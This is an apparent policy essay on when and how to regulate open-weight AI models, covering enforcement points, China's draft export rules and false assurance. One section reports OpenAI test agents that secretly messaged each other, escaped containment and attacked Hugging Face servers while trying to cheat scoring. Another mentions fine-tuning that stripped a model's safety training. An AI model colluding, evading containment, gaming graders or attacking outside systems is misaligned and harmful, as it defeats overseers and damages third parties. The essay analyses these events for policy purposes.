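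In the notation of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, slightly simplified, with B₀ as the later benefit of preserving and B₁ as that of building,

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]).

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the result of choosing now based on averages. The difference can't be negative, because extra information never forces anyone to make a worse choice. Henry showed that officials who use averages will approve irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind risk.

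Publishing weights is irreversible, like building the road, so option value favours delaying the release. But opponents of early rules use the same theory to argue for delaying the law. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out that governments seldom undo regulations. It cites Deloitte's estimate that 67.4% of American regulations have never changed since adoption. Expiry dates don't always help, as Congress several times extended parts of the Patriot Act of 2001 that were due to end in 2005.

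Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considered these two concerns together. A power station can't recover the money it spent on a pollution filter, which is a reason to wait before requiring one, but if the pollution stays in the air for decades, that is a reason to require the filter early. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* likewise finds that the two concerns have opposite effects on when to act. There is no general result on which effect is stronger.

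In Pindyck's simplest model, uncertainty raises the level of harm needed to justify a policy whose costs can't be recovered. The model takes the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify the policy and multiplies it by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that gets closer to 1 as uncertainty grows. If γ is 2, the harm has to be twice as great before the government should act, and if γ is 1.5, three times as great. The case for waiting is weaker for model weights, because they can become public in a day, whereas Pindyck's pollutant builds up gradually, so a short delay adds only a little damage.

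Laws are also easier to reverse than published weights. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and the Commerce Department withdrew its order to Anthropic after 18 days. Deloitte's figure doesn't show that the unchanged regulations were mistakes, or that anyone tried to repeal them. A repeal can't restore the money firms spent on complying, or the projects they abandoned.

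### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Delay has option value only if people learn something during it. OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that waiting gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

Some harms may become visible only when many people use a technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the argument for delaying AI then reverses, and society should adopt it faster to discover the problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to schools and lost jobs as examples. These fit the argument well because a government can respond to them as they develop. It would be reckless to find out this way whether a model can help someone start a pandemic. The argument is also stronger when people can reverse adoption,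 which they can't do once weights are published.

Other models lead to a middle course. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) concludes that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that people learn both by using a technology more widely and by letting time pass, and that the regulator doesn't know how a firm learns. Under these assumptions, a cap on how fast the firm may expand gives the best worst-case guarantee. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) would put some systems through a limited trial, after which the regulator either allows a public release or has the system withdrawn.

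These proposals fit closed models well, because a developer can add users slowly and stop at any time. They fit open-weight releases poorly, because publishing the weights can't be undone, but they could still apply if a developer had to run the model as a closed service for a few months first. Officials would then learn from real use before the weights were published, though they would see less of what people do with a model after removing its safeguards.

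Waiting might also mean relying on the courts. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. This approach suits harms that a company can afford to pay for and a court can trace to it. The damage from a pandemic could easily be too large for the company to pay for and too hard to trace to it.

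### A worked comparison

A short calculation helps show where the two sides disagree. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous and H the harm a dangerous model would do with no rule. Let C be the cost of the rule, e the share of H that an early rule prevents, and f the share that a late rule prevents. Assume that waiting reveals whether the model is dangerous, and that a late rule costs the same as an early one.

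A government that acts early pays C whatever happens. If the danger is real, it also suffers the harm that the rule fails to stop. Its expected total is

C + pH(1 − e).

A government that waits pays nothing if there is no danger. If there is, it adopts the late rule and suffers more of the harm. Its expected total is

p[C + H(1 − f)].

Acting early is better when the first total is smaller, which simplifies to

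C(1 − p) < pH(e − f).

The left side is the expected waste from regulating a danger that did not exist, and the right side is the extra harm that an early rule is expected to prevent.

Suppose H = 100, C = 5, p = 0.2 and f = 0.1. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The left side is 5 × 0.8 = 4. If an early rule prevents half the harm, the right side is 0.2 × 100 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 8, so acting early is better. If it prevents only 15%, the right side is 0.2 × 100 × (0.15 − 0.1) = 1, so waiting is better.

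| | Early rule prevents 50% | Early rule prevents 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total if the government acts early | 15 | 22 |
| Expected total if it waits | 19 | 19 |
| Expected total if it never acts | 20 | 20 |

The weak early rule is worse than no rule at all. With the other numbers unchanged, early action is the better choice only if e is above 0.3. A more effective rule lowers the chance of danger needed to justify acting early. At e = 0.5, p has to be above only about 11%, compared with 50% at e = 0.15.

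Ball in effect argues that f is almost as large as e, because governments would react in time. Alexander believes much the same about hacking, but thinks f is close to zero for an AI takeover. The American telecommunications agency wanted to raise f by preparing in advance. If a government can act on a clear warning before the weights spread, e and f are nearly equal and waiting is the better choice at any realistic cost.

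The assumption that waiting reveals the truth favours waiting. If the government instead learned nothing, a late rule would cost 5 and prevent only 2 of expected harm, so the government would never adopt it, and the expected total from waiting would rise from 19 to 20. In practice, waiting reveals part of the truth. An early rule that requires testing may also produce evidence that nobody would otherwise have, and the formula leaves out this benefit.

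The assumption that both rules cost the same is just as doubtful. If an early rule is badly aimed and costs 10, while a better-informed late rule costs 5, the total for acting early is 20, which makes it the worse choice even though it prevents half the harm. A late rule could instead cost more, if officials write it in a panic or if many businesses already depend on what it forbids. In this example, though, a late rule prevents only 10 of harm in a real emergency, so a sensible government would not adopt it if it cost more than 10.

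Single numbers for p and H hide how little anyone knows about them. A 2% chance of a harm of 1,000 gives the same expected harm as a 20% chance of 100, and early action at e = 0.5 wins by almost the same margin. But officials might be able to check a 20% chance against experience, which they can hardly do for a 2% chance of something that has never happened. Someone who fears extinction can make H so large that early action wins whenever e is even slightly above f. The formula also treats the danger as a single event. If dangerous models keep arriving, a rule that comes too late for one can still prevent harm from the next, which makes f larger.

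The value of e is the easiest to overestimate, because people tend to imagine a rule that everyone obeys. Suppose a rule would prevent 60% of the harm if it bound every developer, but half the harm would come from models whose developers are beyond its reach. The rule would then prevent only 30% of the harm, so e is 0.3, and acting early no longer has an advantage in this example.

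## What a rule can enforce before and after release

In the worked comparison, an early rule lost its advantage once half the harm came from developers beyond its reach. How much harm a rule prevents therefore depends on enforcement. The regulator must be able to detect a breach, reach whoever committed it, and impose a penalty that would change what that person or company does. If any of these conditions isn't met, the rule is weak, even if it is well written.

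Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at points where a government can block something. Those points range from the chips used for training to the copy on a private computer. Enforcement generally gets harder toward the end of that range, where governments have to control files rather than physical objects and many users rather than a few companies. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have historically been far less effective for software and data than for physical goods.

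### Chips

Advanced chips are scarce physical goods that few companies can make, so their role in AI is a little like that of fissile material in nuclear weapons. A government can count them at the factory and fine the seller, but it has more trouble seeing where they go next. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets for Chinese buyers. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised places. That would help officials detect a breach, but they would still have to enforce the rule against a reseller in another country who makes a good profit from the trade.

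Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, and a rule about selling chips does not stop them.

American policy on chip exports has been unsteady. President Trump scrapped Biden's main rule in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while Congress was trying to tighten them. Companies have less reason to fear a penalty if they expect the current administration or the next one to drop the rule.

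### Training

A rule on training can require developers to report large runs or get a licence for them. Honest domestic companies will comply. Officials' ability to detect a run that somebody wants to hide depends on its size, as a rough calculation can show.

A chip of the class of Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If training achieves 40% of that, one chip does

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

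A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes, so the electricity company would notice. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 needed fewer than 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which 2,000 of the same chips could do in 100 days. Those chips would fit in 250 servers. A smuggling network could plausibly supply that many, and they would not stand out in an ordinary data centre.

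Governments have tended to set their thresholds at the larger figure. In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, the rule would not have covered even GPT-5. The analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk in June 2026 that the Trump administration was not enforcing these earlier controls on exporting models, even as it imposed its new order on Anthropic.

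### Access to closed models

A developer needs a large number of a closed model's answers to distil it. The company that runs the model sees every request but may not recognise which ones are meant for distillation. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to three Chinese laboratories averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce.

Anthropic can close such accounts, but the laboratory can open more. Only a government can impose a penalty that would hurt a company in Beijing, for example by putting it on the Entity List and cutting it off from American suppliers. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the Trump administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. By mid-October, the administration had not listed the open-weight developers.

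Rules that bind developers of closed models are much easier to enforce. Anthropic shut off two models within hours of receiving the June order because it was an American company with a great deal to lose. Chatham House suggests that governments should control which queries people may run on advanced models, at what scale, and who may access the models through the cloud. A developer could implement such rules without shutting everyone out, though identity checks would burden honest customers, and a determined laboratory could hire people to pass them.

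Even perfect control of access would not stop independent replication. Z.ai came close to matching Mythos Preview in four months, although Anthropic had restricted access to the model. This suggests that keeping one model private delays competitors by months at most. It doesn't show that controls on distillation are useless, because Z.ai may have learned from other companies' models in the meantime.

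### Publication of weights

In theory, a rule on publishing weights is the easiest of all to enforce. A regulator will almost certainly notice when a developer publishes weights, because the developer wants people to download them. If the developer is a company in the regulator's own country, the regulator can also fine it heavily.

A rule restricting the release of model weights works only by deterrence. A customs officer who misses one shipment of chips can still limit the buyer's supply by stopping the next one. If a developer releases weights anyway, the regulator can punish it, which may discourage other developers, but the weights stay in circulation. Penalties also do little to deter an anonymous leaker or a foreign company with few assets in the country.

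American export law mostly doesn't restrict the release of open model weights. The regulations generally don't apply to published information, and the January 2025 rule left out open-weight models. An article in Just Security connects that omission to the kind of backlash that met SB 1047. It argues that export controls on open models would be porous, and that officials should base decisions about how a developer may release a model on that model's risks. An August 2026 essay in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

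### Whether weights are speech

Even a narrow rule that blocked the release of only those models that failed a safety test would face a constitutional objection in the United States. The First Amendment protects the freedom to publish, and American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Requiring a licence to publish weights closely resembles a prior restraint.

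The US government's controls on encryption software in the 1990s are a precedent of sorts. The government required a licence to export the software and treated posting the code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code was protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before any final ruling, so the opinion is not binding.

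The First Amendment may apply differently to weights than to source code, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, whereas nobody learns anything by reading a trillion numbers. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. But they also regard restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, so a government that relied on their view of weights should expect a court challenge.

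Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the First Amendment status of weights is unclear but would build the amendment's protections into any licensing system anyway. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly or go to court and prove that the film was unprotected, and the court had to rule promptly.

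A legislature with a year to spare can write deadlines and court review into a licensing law, but an official trying to stop a release within days probably can't. The June order against Anthropic had neither. A judge who found a hurried order unlawful might suspend it for only a week while the government appealed, but a developer could publish the model in that time.

The objection is much weaker at other control points. Selling a chip is not speech, and requiring cloud companies to act against criminal customers doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

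### Large-scale hosting

Most people who use a very large open-weight model pay another company to run it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. That leaves a fairly small number of hosting companies, which have known addresses and money to lose. Stout argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. They can do much of what the developer of a closed model does, including watching for harmful requests and banning users.

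The developers also have a commercial interest in hosting. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving away the weights and selling the services around them. A company that makes its money from those services may agree to conditions on hosting to keep foreign customers, even if no foreign government could have stopped it from publishing the weights.

Hosting rules have a large gap, though. A company that offers GLM-5.3 as a service knows what its customers are using, but one that rents out bare machines may not know that a customer has loaded and run the model unless it inspects that customer's private work. Criminals can also choose a host in a country without such rules, and Chatham House warns that circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between national regimes.

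Hosting rules will also become less effective as more capable models run on personal devices. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that some open-weight models already do. If a large open-weight model gains an ability four to seven months after a closed one, and a model that fits on a consumer graphics card gains it after twelve, as the study that Epoch AI lists suggests, hosting rules would cover the ability for only the five to eight months in between. This estimate is crude, because small models may take longer to catch up on dangerous abilities than on general tests. It still suggests that hosting rules can delay wide access but not prevent it.

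### A downloaded copy

Once somebody runs a model on their own machine, rules on its use become nearly impossible to enforce because no company sees the requests. A law could forbid people to possess the file, but the police would usually find it only after arresting the owner for something else. Someone planning mass murder already risks life in prison and won't be deterred by a fine for an illegal download. Researchers and businesses are the most likely to obey, and a government has the least reason to stop them.

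Ordinary criminal law still applies to what people do with a released model. Police can investigate a hacking gang without knowing which model it used, so punishing the crime is more practical than trying to control copies of the weights.

### The line China drew

The Chinese government can bind the leading open-weight developers, which American rules on publication can't reach. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a release, by legal or other means, and infers from the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see either model as an unacceptable risk. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, since the state watches the Chinese internet closely enough to trace any campaign that reached many people.

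On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of exports that are banned or need a licence. The official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), classifies 23 of them as AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as part of China's rivalry with the US, although the commerce ministry denied that it was aimed at any country.

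In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said China would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. For large models, the test is whether restricted technology is transferred from China to another country. Selling access to a model doesn't count as such a transfer.

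| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access through an interface, app or website | No export licence |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| Installation on servers abroad | Export licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Export licence, which can be automatic |
| Publication as open source | Export licence, automatic and almost immediate |
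| Technology already published | Outside the controls |

The American order of June 2026 treated online access as an export, while a Chinese draft would not. The Chinese approach to online access is more sensible for safety, because a developer can monitor online users and cut them off. But the draft is oddly lenient towards publishing weights. A company that installs a restricted model for one foreign customer may face a full review, while a company that releases the weights to everybody gets a licence almost at once.

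This makes more sense if the main purpose is commercial and strategic. *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that China wants to keep research and intellectual property at home while selling access abroad. The spokesperson also said the draft aims to support open source.

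The draft would cover a large model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, if it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the global top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would have qualified, but Moonshot had already published it. The ranking test could cover efficient models that a compute threshold would miss, but Reuters found that the draft doesn't identify which rankings count. A person briefed on the matter said that researchers at major laboratories were also unsure whether the rules apply to foreign-owned servers abroad.

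One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* that six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company had confirmed this when Reuters asked. The account added that China would ban exports of models trained on its "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

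So far the policy has not visibly slowed releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after registration began. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the releases. If the draft becomes final, officials would only have to stop granting the automatic licence. They could see a breach at once, and the companies are few, based in China and dependent on the government's goodwill. China's government is the one best able to enforce a rule on publishing the strongest open weights, but for now it has decided to let developers publish them.

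### Whether outside controls buy time

Other governments can try to slow Chinese developers by restricting what they need. Reuters reported in November 2026 that limits on chips and action against distillation were delaying models from Z.ai and Moonshot. Chip limits could cause such delays because, according to Webster, companies that are short of chips struggle to serve their users and train their next model at the same time. Even Chatham House, which is sceptical of chip controls, accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power.

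Critics reply that the controls spur substitutes. DeepSeek built a highly competitive model for far less money than its American rivals, which Chatham House attributes to better memory management and computer-generated training data. Chatham House also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in 2023 despite American controls on 5G technology. Stout's example of the 2007 export rule supports this argument, since the affected Chinese companies filed more patents afterward.

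Both sides may be right, because a shortage causes delay immediately, while a substitute takes years to develop. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. Just Security similarly argues that controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. That is a serious failing if the policy is meant to secure the lead, but it matters less if the aim is to gain a few months to finish a law or repair software.

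Suppose the controls lengthened the capability lag from four months to seven. A law that took six months, as SB 53's disclosure duties did counting from the July amendment, would arrive in time instead of two months late. A law that took twelve months would still be five months late.

Nobody knows how much chip controls have actually delayed open-weight models. UK AISI's estimate of how far these models lag in hacking fell between 2025 and July 2026, although chip controls of some kind were in force throughout. So the controls did not stop open-weight models from catching up, but there is no way to tell how fast they would have caught up without controls, because China's progress with unlimited chips can't be observed.

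Chip controls may also encourage companies to publish their models' weights, which supporters of the controls don't want. A company without enough chips to serve its own customers has more reason to let others run its model. Webster lists this among the attractions of open release for Chinese start-ups, along with publicity, investment and talent. If he is right, the controls delay the next Chinese model but make its developer more likely to publish the weights.

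### What a rule gains by being early

The gain from acting early varies a great deal between control points.

| Control point | If the rule is in force before the ability spreads | If the government makes the same rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slows later foreign models, but leaves more time for substitutes | Leaves delivered chips in use and slows the next generation |
| Training | Warns officials before the model exists | Covers only later models |
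| Access to closed models | Makes the ability harder to copy | Protects newer abilities only |
| Publication | Can delay or stop the release | Does nothing about the published file |
| Large-scale hosting | Imposes duties from the first day | Works almost as well while the model needs costly hardware |
| Private copies | Does little | Does little |

The difference is greatest at publication, but only for developers the government can regulate. In 2026, an American law could bind companies such as Amazon, but not Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot, whose open-weight models are better than Amazon's best.

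Chip rules need the most lead time because a company may train on a chip for years after buying it. A limit imposed in the month when a dangerous ability appears would hardly affect the open-weight model that follows four to seven months later, since its developer may already have the chips it needs.

Rules on hosting lose the least from delay. Even after a large model is released, a government can still require the main hosts to check their customers and watch for abuse, and this would cover existing users as well as new ones. The government would have to act before models that fit on a home computer had the same ability. By Epoch AI's figures, that would give it less than a year from the closed model's release.

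## When an unenforceable rule gives false assurance

Critics say an unenforceable rule can do harm by creating false assurance, which is when people believe a rule protects them more than it does and so take fewer other precautions. How likely this is depends on how the rule fails, and people arguing about open-weight models often treat four kinds of failure as one.

### Four ways a rule can fail

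An unenforceable rule, such as a ban on keeping a model on a private disk, requires something that no regulator could check or compel. An unenforced rule is one that a regulator could apply but doesn't, for lack of staff, money or political will. The American controls on exporting models were unenforced in June 2026, if Chris McGuire was right that officials were ignoring them. A misdirected rule misses the harm even when everyone obeys it. President Biden's 2023 order was misdirected because its description of worrying models covered an older Llama but not a smaller, better one. A displacing rule works where it applies, but sends the activity somewhere with less supervision.

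These failures need different remedies. More inspectors would fix an unenforced rule but would do nothing about private copies. Legislators have to rewrite a misdirected rule. To limit displacement, they need either agreements with other countries or a legal alternative good enough that most people stay with it.

A failed rule leaves people worse off than no rule only if they overrate its protection and, as a result, drop another precaution that would have prevented more harm than the rule does. Often people don't overrate the protection. If a government banned possession of GLM-5.3, few security managers would believe that criminals had deleted their copies.

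A rule gives false assurance only if its failure is hard to see. An unenforced rule looks the same on paper as an enforced one. Secret violations can also mislead people, as when the Soviet Union kept making biological weapons after joining the treaty that banned them. A misdirected rule may be the most deceptive, because companies do comply and officials can honestly report it. When a rule drives activity elsewhere, official figures also look good, because the activity disappears from the places where officials count it. This displacement can do harm even if it fools nobody, because officials who know where the users went may still be unable to monitor them.

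### Child-resistant caps

Binding AI rules are too new to show whether people relax behind them, so the evidence comes from other safety rules. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi examined in 1984 whether poisonings among children under five had then departed from their earlier trend. For aspirin he found no significant change. Poisonings from analgesics, or painkillers, rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. After allowing for growing sales, he attributed 47% of the rise to an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972, and estimated that the rule had led to 3,500 extra poisonings a year. (The arithmetic roughly works: 47% of 0.4 per 1,000, among about 17 million young children, is 3,200.)

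Viscusi attributed this to a "lulling effect", in which parents thought the caps made bottles childproof and grew careless with medicines in general, including those without the caps. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post that reprints his conclusion, describes the 3,500 poisonings as deaths. That can't be right, because only 58 children under five died from swallowing aspirin or its substitutes in 1970, according to CDC's *Unintentional Poisoning Among Young Children*.

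Some parents also left the caps off because they were hard to open. That is a drawback of the rule but not false assurance, since an irritated parent may know exactly how well the cap works. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Caregivers to blame for half of kids poisoned by prescription medications* (2020) reports that in more than half of the cases where young children swallowed prescription pills, an adult had already taken the pills out of the safety packaging. Either false assurance or the difficulty of opening the caps could explain this.

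The figure of 3,500 is weak evidence for lulling because it is a remainder, which includes the effects of any other change in the 1970s that affected how often children swallowed painkillers. Viscusi's wider study, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), concedes that the rule's precise contribution can't be separated from other shifts in behaviour.

Other research contradicts Viscusi's finding on aspirin. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* estimates that the packaging cut ingestions of baby aspirin by 45% to 55% within two to three years. CDC counted 58 deaths from aspirin and its substitutes in 1970 and 18 in 1978. A simple before-and-after comparison credits the caps with any decline that was already under way, which is why Viscusi looked at the trend. But staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency in charge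 of the rule, allowed for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in consumption, and still estimate in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* that the caps on aspirin and oral prescription medicines saved about 700 children.

According to CDC, the rate of emergency visits by children under five who had swallowed a regulated product fell from 2.9 to 2.0 per 1,000 between 1974 and 1981. For unregulated products, the rate rose from 3.2 to 3.3. Even if careless parents caused all of that rise, it offset only a ninth of the fall.

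Viscusi's later work on cigarette lighters is even more reassuring. *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions* (Viscusi and Cavallo, 1994) describes a field test of child-resistant lighters in 200 homes with young children, commissioned by the manufacturer BIC. Of the children tested, 38% could work an ordinary lighter and 5% could work the child-resistant one, a drop of 87%. Parents' concern about lighter safety fell by 37%, but their carelessness would have cancelled the gain only if children had got hold of lighters more than seven times as often. The United States made child-resistant mechanisms compulsory in 1994, and lighter injuries among children under five fell by 71% relative to the trend for adults.

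### Masks

The Covid-19 pandemic offered another test, because many governments ordered people to wear masks while also asking them to keep their distance. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used location data from Americans' phones and found that after a mask order, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more. They couldn't tell whether transmission rose or fell overall.

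Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence that face coverings increased or reduced adherence. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept the same distance or more. One laboratory study suggests a reason for caution about the laboratory results, because its participants kept farther than usual from people without masks but came no closer than usual to people with them.

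The theory that people respond to safety measures by taking more risks draws heavily on Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety standards. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about HIV prevention, says later work proved his results wrong.

People do sometimes take less care when a safety rule is in place, but the better-measured cases suggest that this usually cancels only part of the protection. That is less comforting when the rule gives little protection to begin with. A lighter that most small children can't operate can make up for a lot of parental carelessness, but a law that open-weight developers can ignore can make up for very little.

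### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To see their full ability, it had weakened their trained refusals and left off the filters it uses in public products (OpenAI, 2026). It relied instead on isolating the models, which could install software through an internal server but had no direct access to the internet.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, a safety research group, to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone but that found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way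 to cheat the scoring system. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A ban on publishing weights would not have covered it, and neither would a safety test before release or a licence for foreign customers. A government with all three rules might have thought, wrongly in this case, that it had dealt with dangerous hacking models. Preventing the break-in required rules for work inside the laboratory, such as how developers contain and monitor the agents they test.

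A rule on open release still has a purpose. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Once they do, anyone could run such agents deliberately. The two dangers need separate rules, and each should be judged by the harm it is meant to prevent.

If anything made OpenAI complacent, it was the agents' isolation, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a law did. In late May, a team at the company noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents overloaded the internal server, and security staff repaired it and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know how significant the messages were. They seem to have trusted a barrier that the agents had already crossed. By then, the company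 had deliberately switched off several others.

The incident also shows how a restriction could reduce precautions without misleading anyone. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to contain and reconstruct the attack. Tse and colleagues also list incident response among the uses of open-weight models, because defenders can adapt them and run them on their own machines without depending on a few closed providers. A broad ban could take that tool away, but a rule that blocked only models that failed a safety test would leave defenders with older models. Closed developers can also give defenders special access, as OpenAI later did for Hugging Face, although a company under attack from a developer's agents may not want to rely on that developer for help.

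### Where restricted users go

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the fullest case that restricting access to models pushes users elsewhere. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes from the perspective of countries that can't train frontier models and depend on downloading them. He argues that if a government restricts access without offering an alternative, users turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules, which reduces oversight but may not reduce risk.

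His evidence includes the US Justice Department's breakup of a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had forbidden. Both findings show that people evade restrictions, but they don't measure how much activity moved or how closely anyone had supervised it before, and neither is about a restriction on open weights.

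Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer is already unsupervised, so a restriction that pushes that person to a closed service increases supervision. The displacement Gomes fears is more likely when a government restricts a monitored service. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 is a better example than any he gives, because a customer who switched to running GLM-5.2 privately would have left a monitored system for an unmonitored one. Nobody has published a count of how many customers made that switch.

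Gomes makes a stronger case that some rules are misdirected. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. But removing safeguards takes very little computation, so the most dangerous changes can fall far below the legal threshold. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through the company's own fine-tuning service. He concludes that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place, since closed models share it. That goes too far, because the developer of a closed model can inspect fine-tuning requests and withdraw the service.

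His own proposal is to build verification into AI chips to prove what the chips have been used for. He admits that older chips would escape verification for years, but replies that door locks don't stop every burglary either. That is a fair defence, but supporters of release rules can make the same one. His argument against restriction is also conditional, because he accepts that a government could keep track of more users by combining restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services.

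### What an imperfect rule can still do

According to *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, child-resistant caps work mainly by slowing children down, which gives an adult time to step in. A rule that delays an open-weight release by three months could help in the same way if software companies spend those months repairing flaws. Delay is therefore the benefit that false assurance most easily destroys. If the companies take the rule as a reason to postpone repairs, they will be no better prepared when the model is released.

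A rule can also make people more careful by showing that the authorities take a danger seriously. One study in Millest and colleagues' review found that attention to distancing fell when a mask order covered only public transport, rose when the government extended the order to bars and restaurants, and rose again when it covered all public spaces. A law on dangerous models might similarly prompt a hospital to review its defences, but this is a guess based on a very different setting.

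Reporting duties are useful even when a government can't prevent the harm. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but only because the company invited them, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says it disclosed any important omission that resulted. It also admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A legal right to this access would remove the need for an invitation. A duty to report any escape from a test environment might have produced a warning in late May, six weeks before the attack, if someone at OpenAI had recognised what the team had seen.

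A rule may also help courts after the damage is done. A judge deciding whether a developer was careless can consider whether it met the legal standard, even if no regulator had checked beforehand. That would reduce the uncertainty that AI Frontiers described for developers of open-weight models. But a developer may argue that obeying a weak rule was careful enough.

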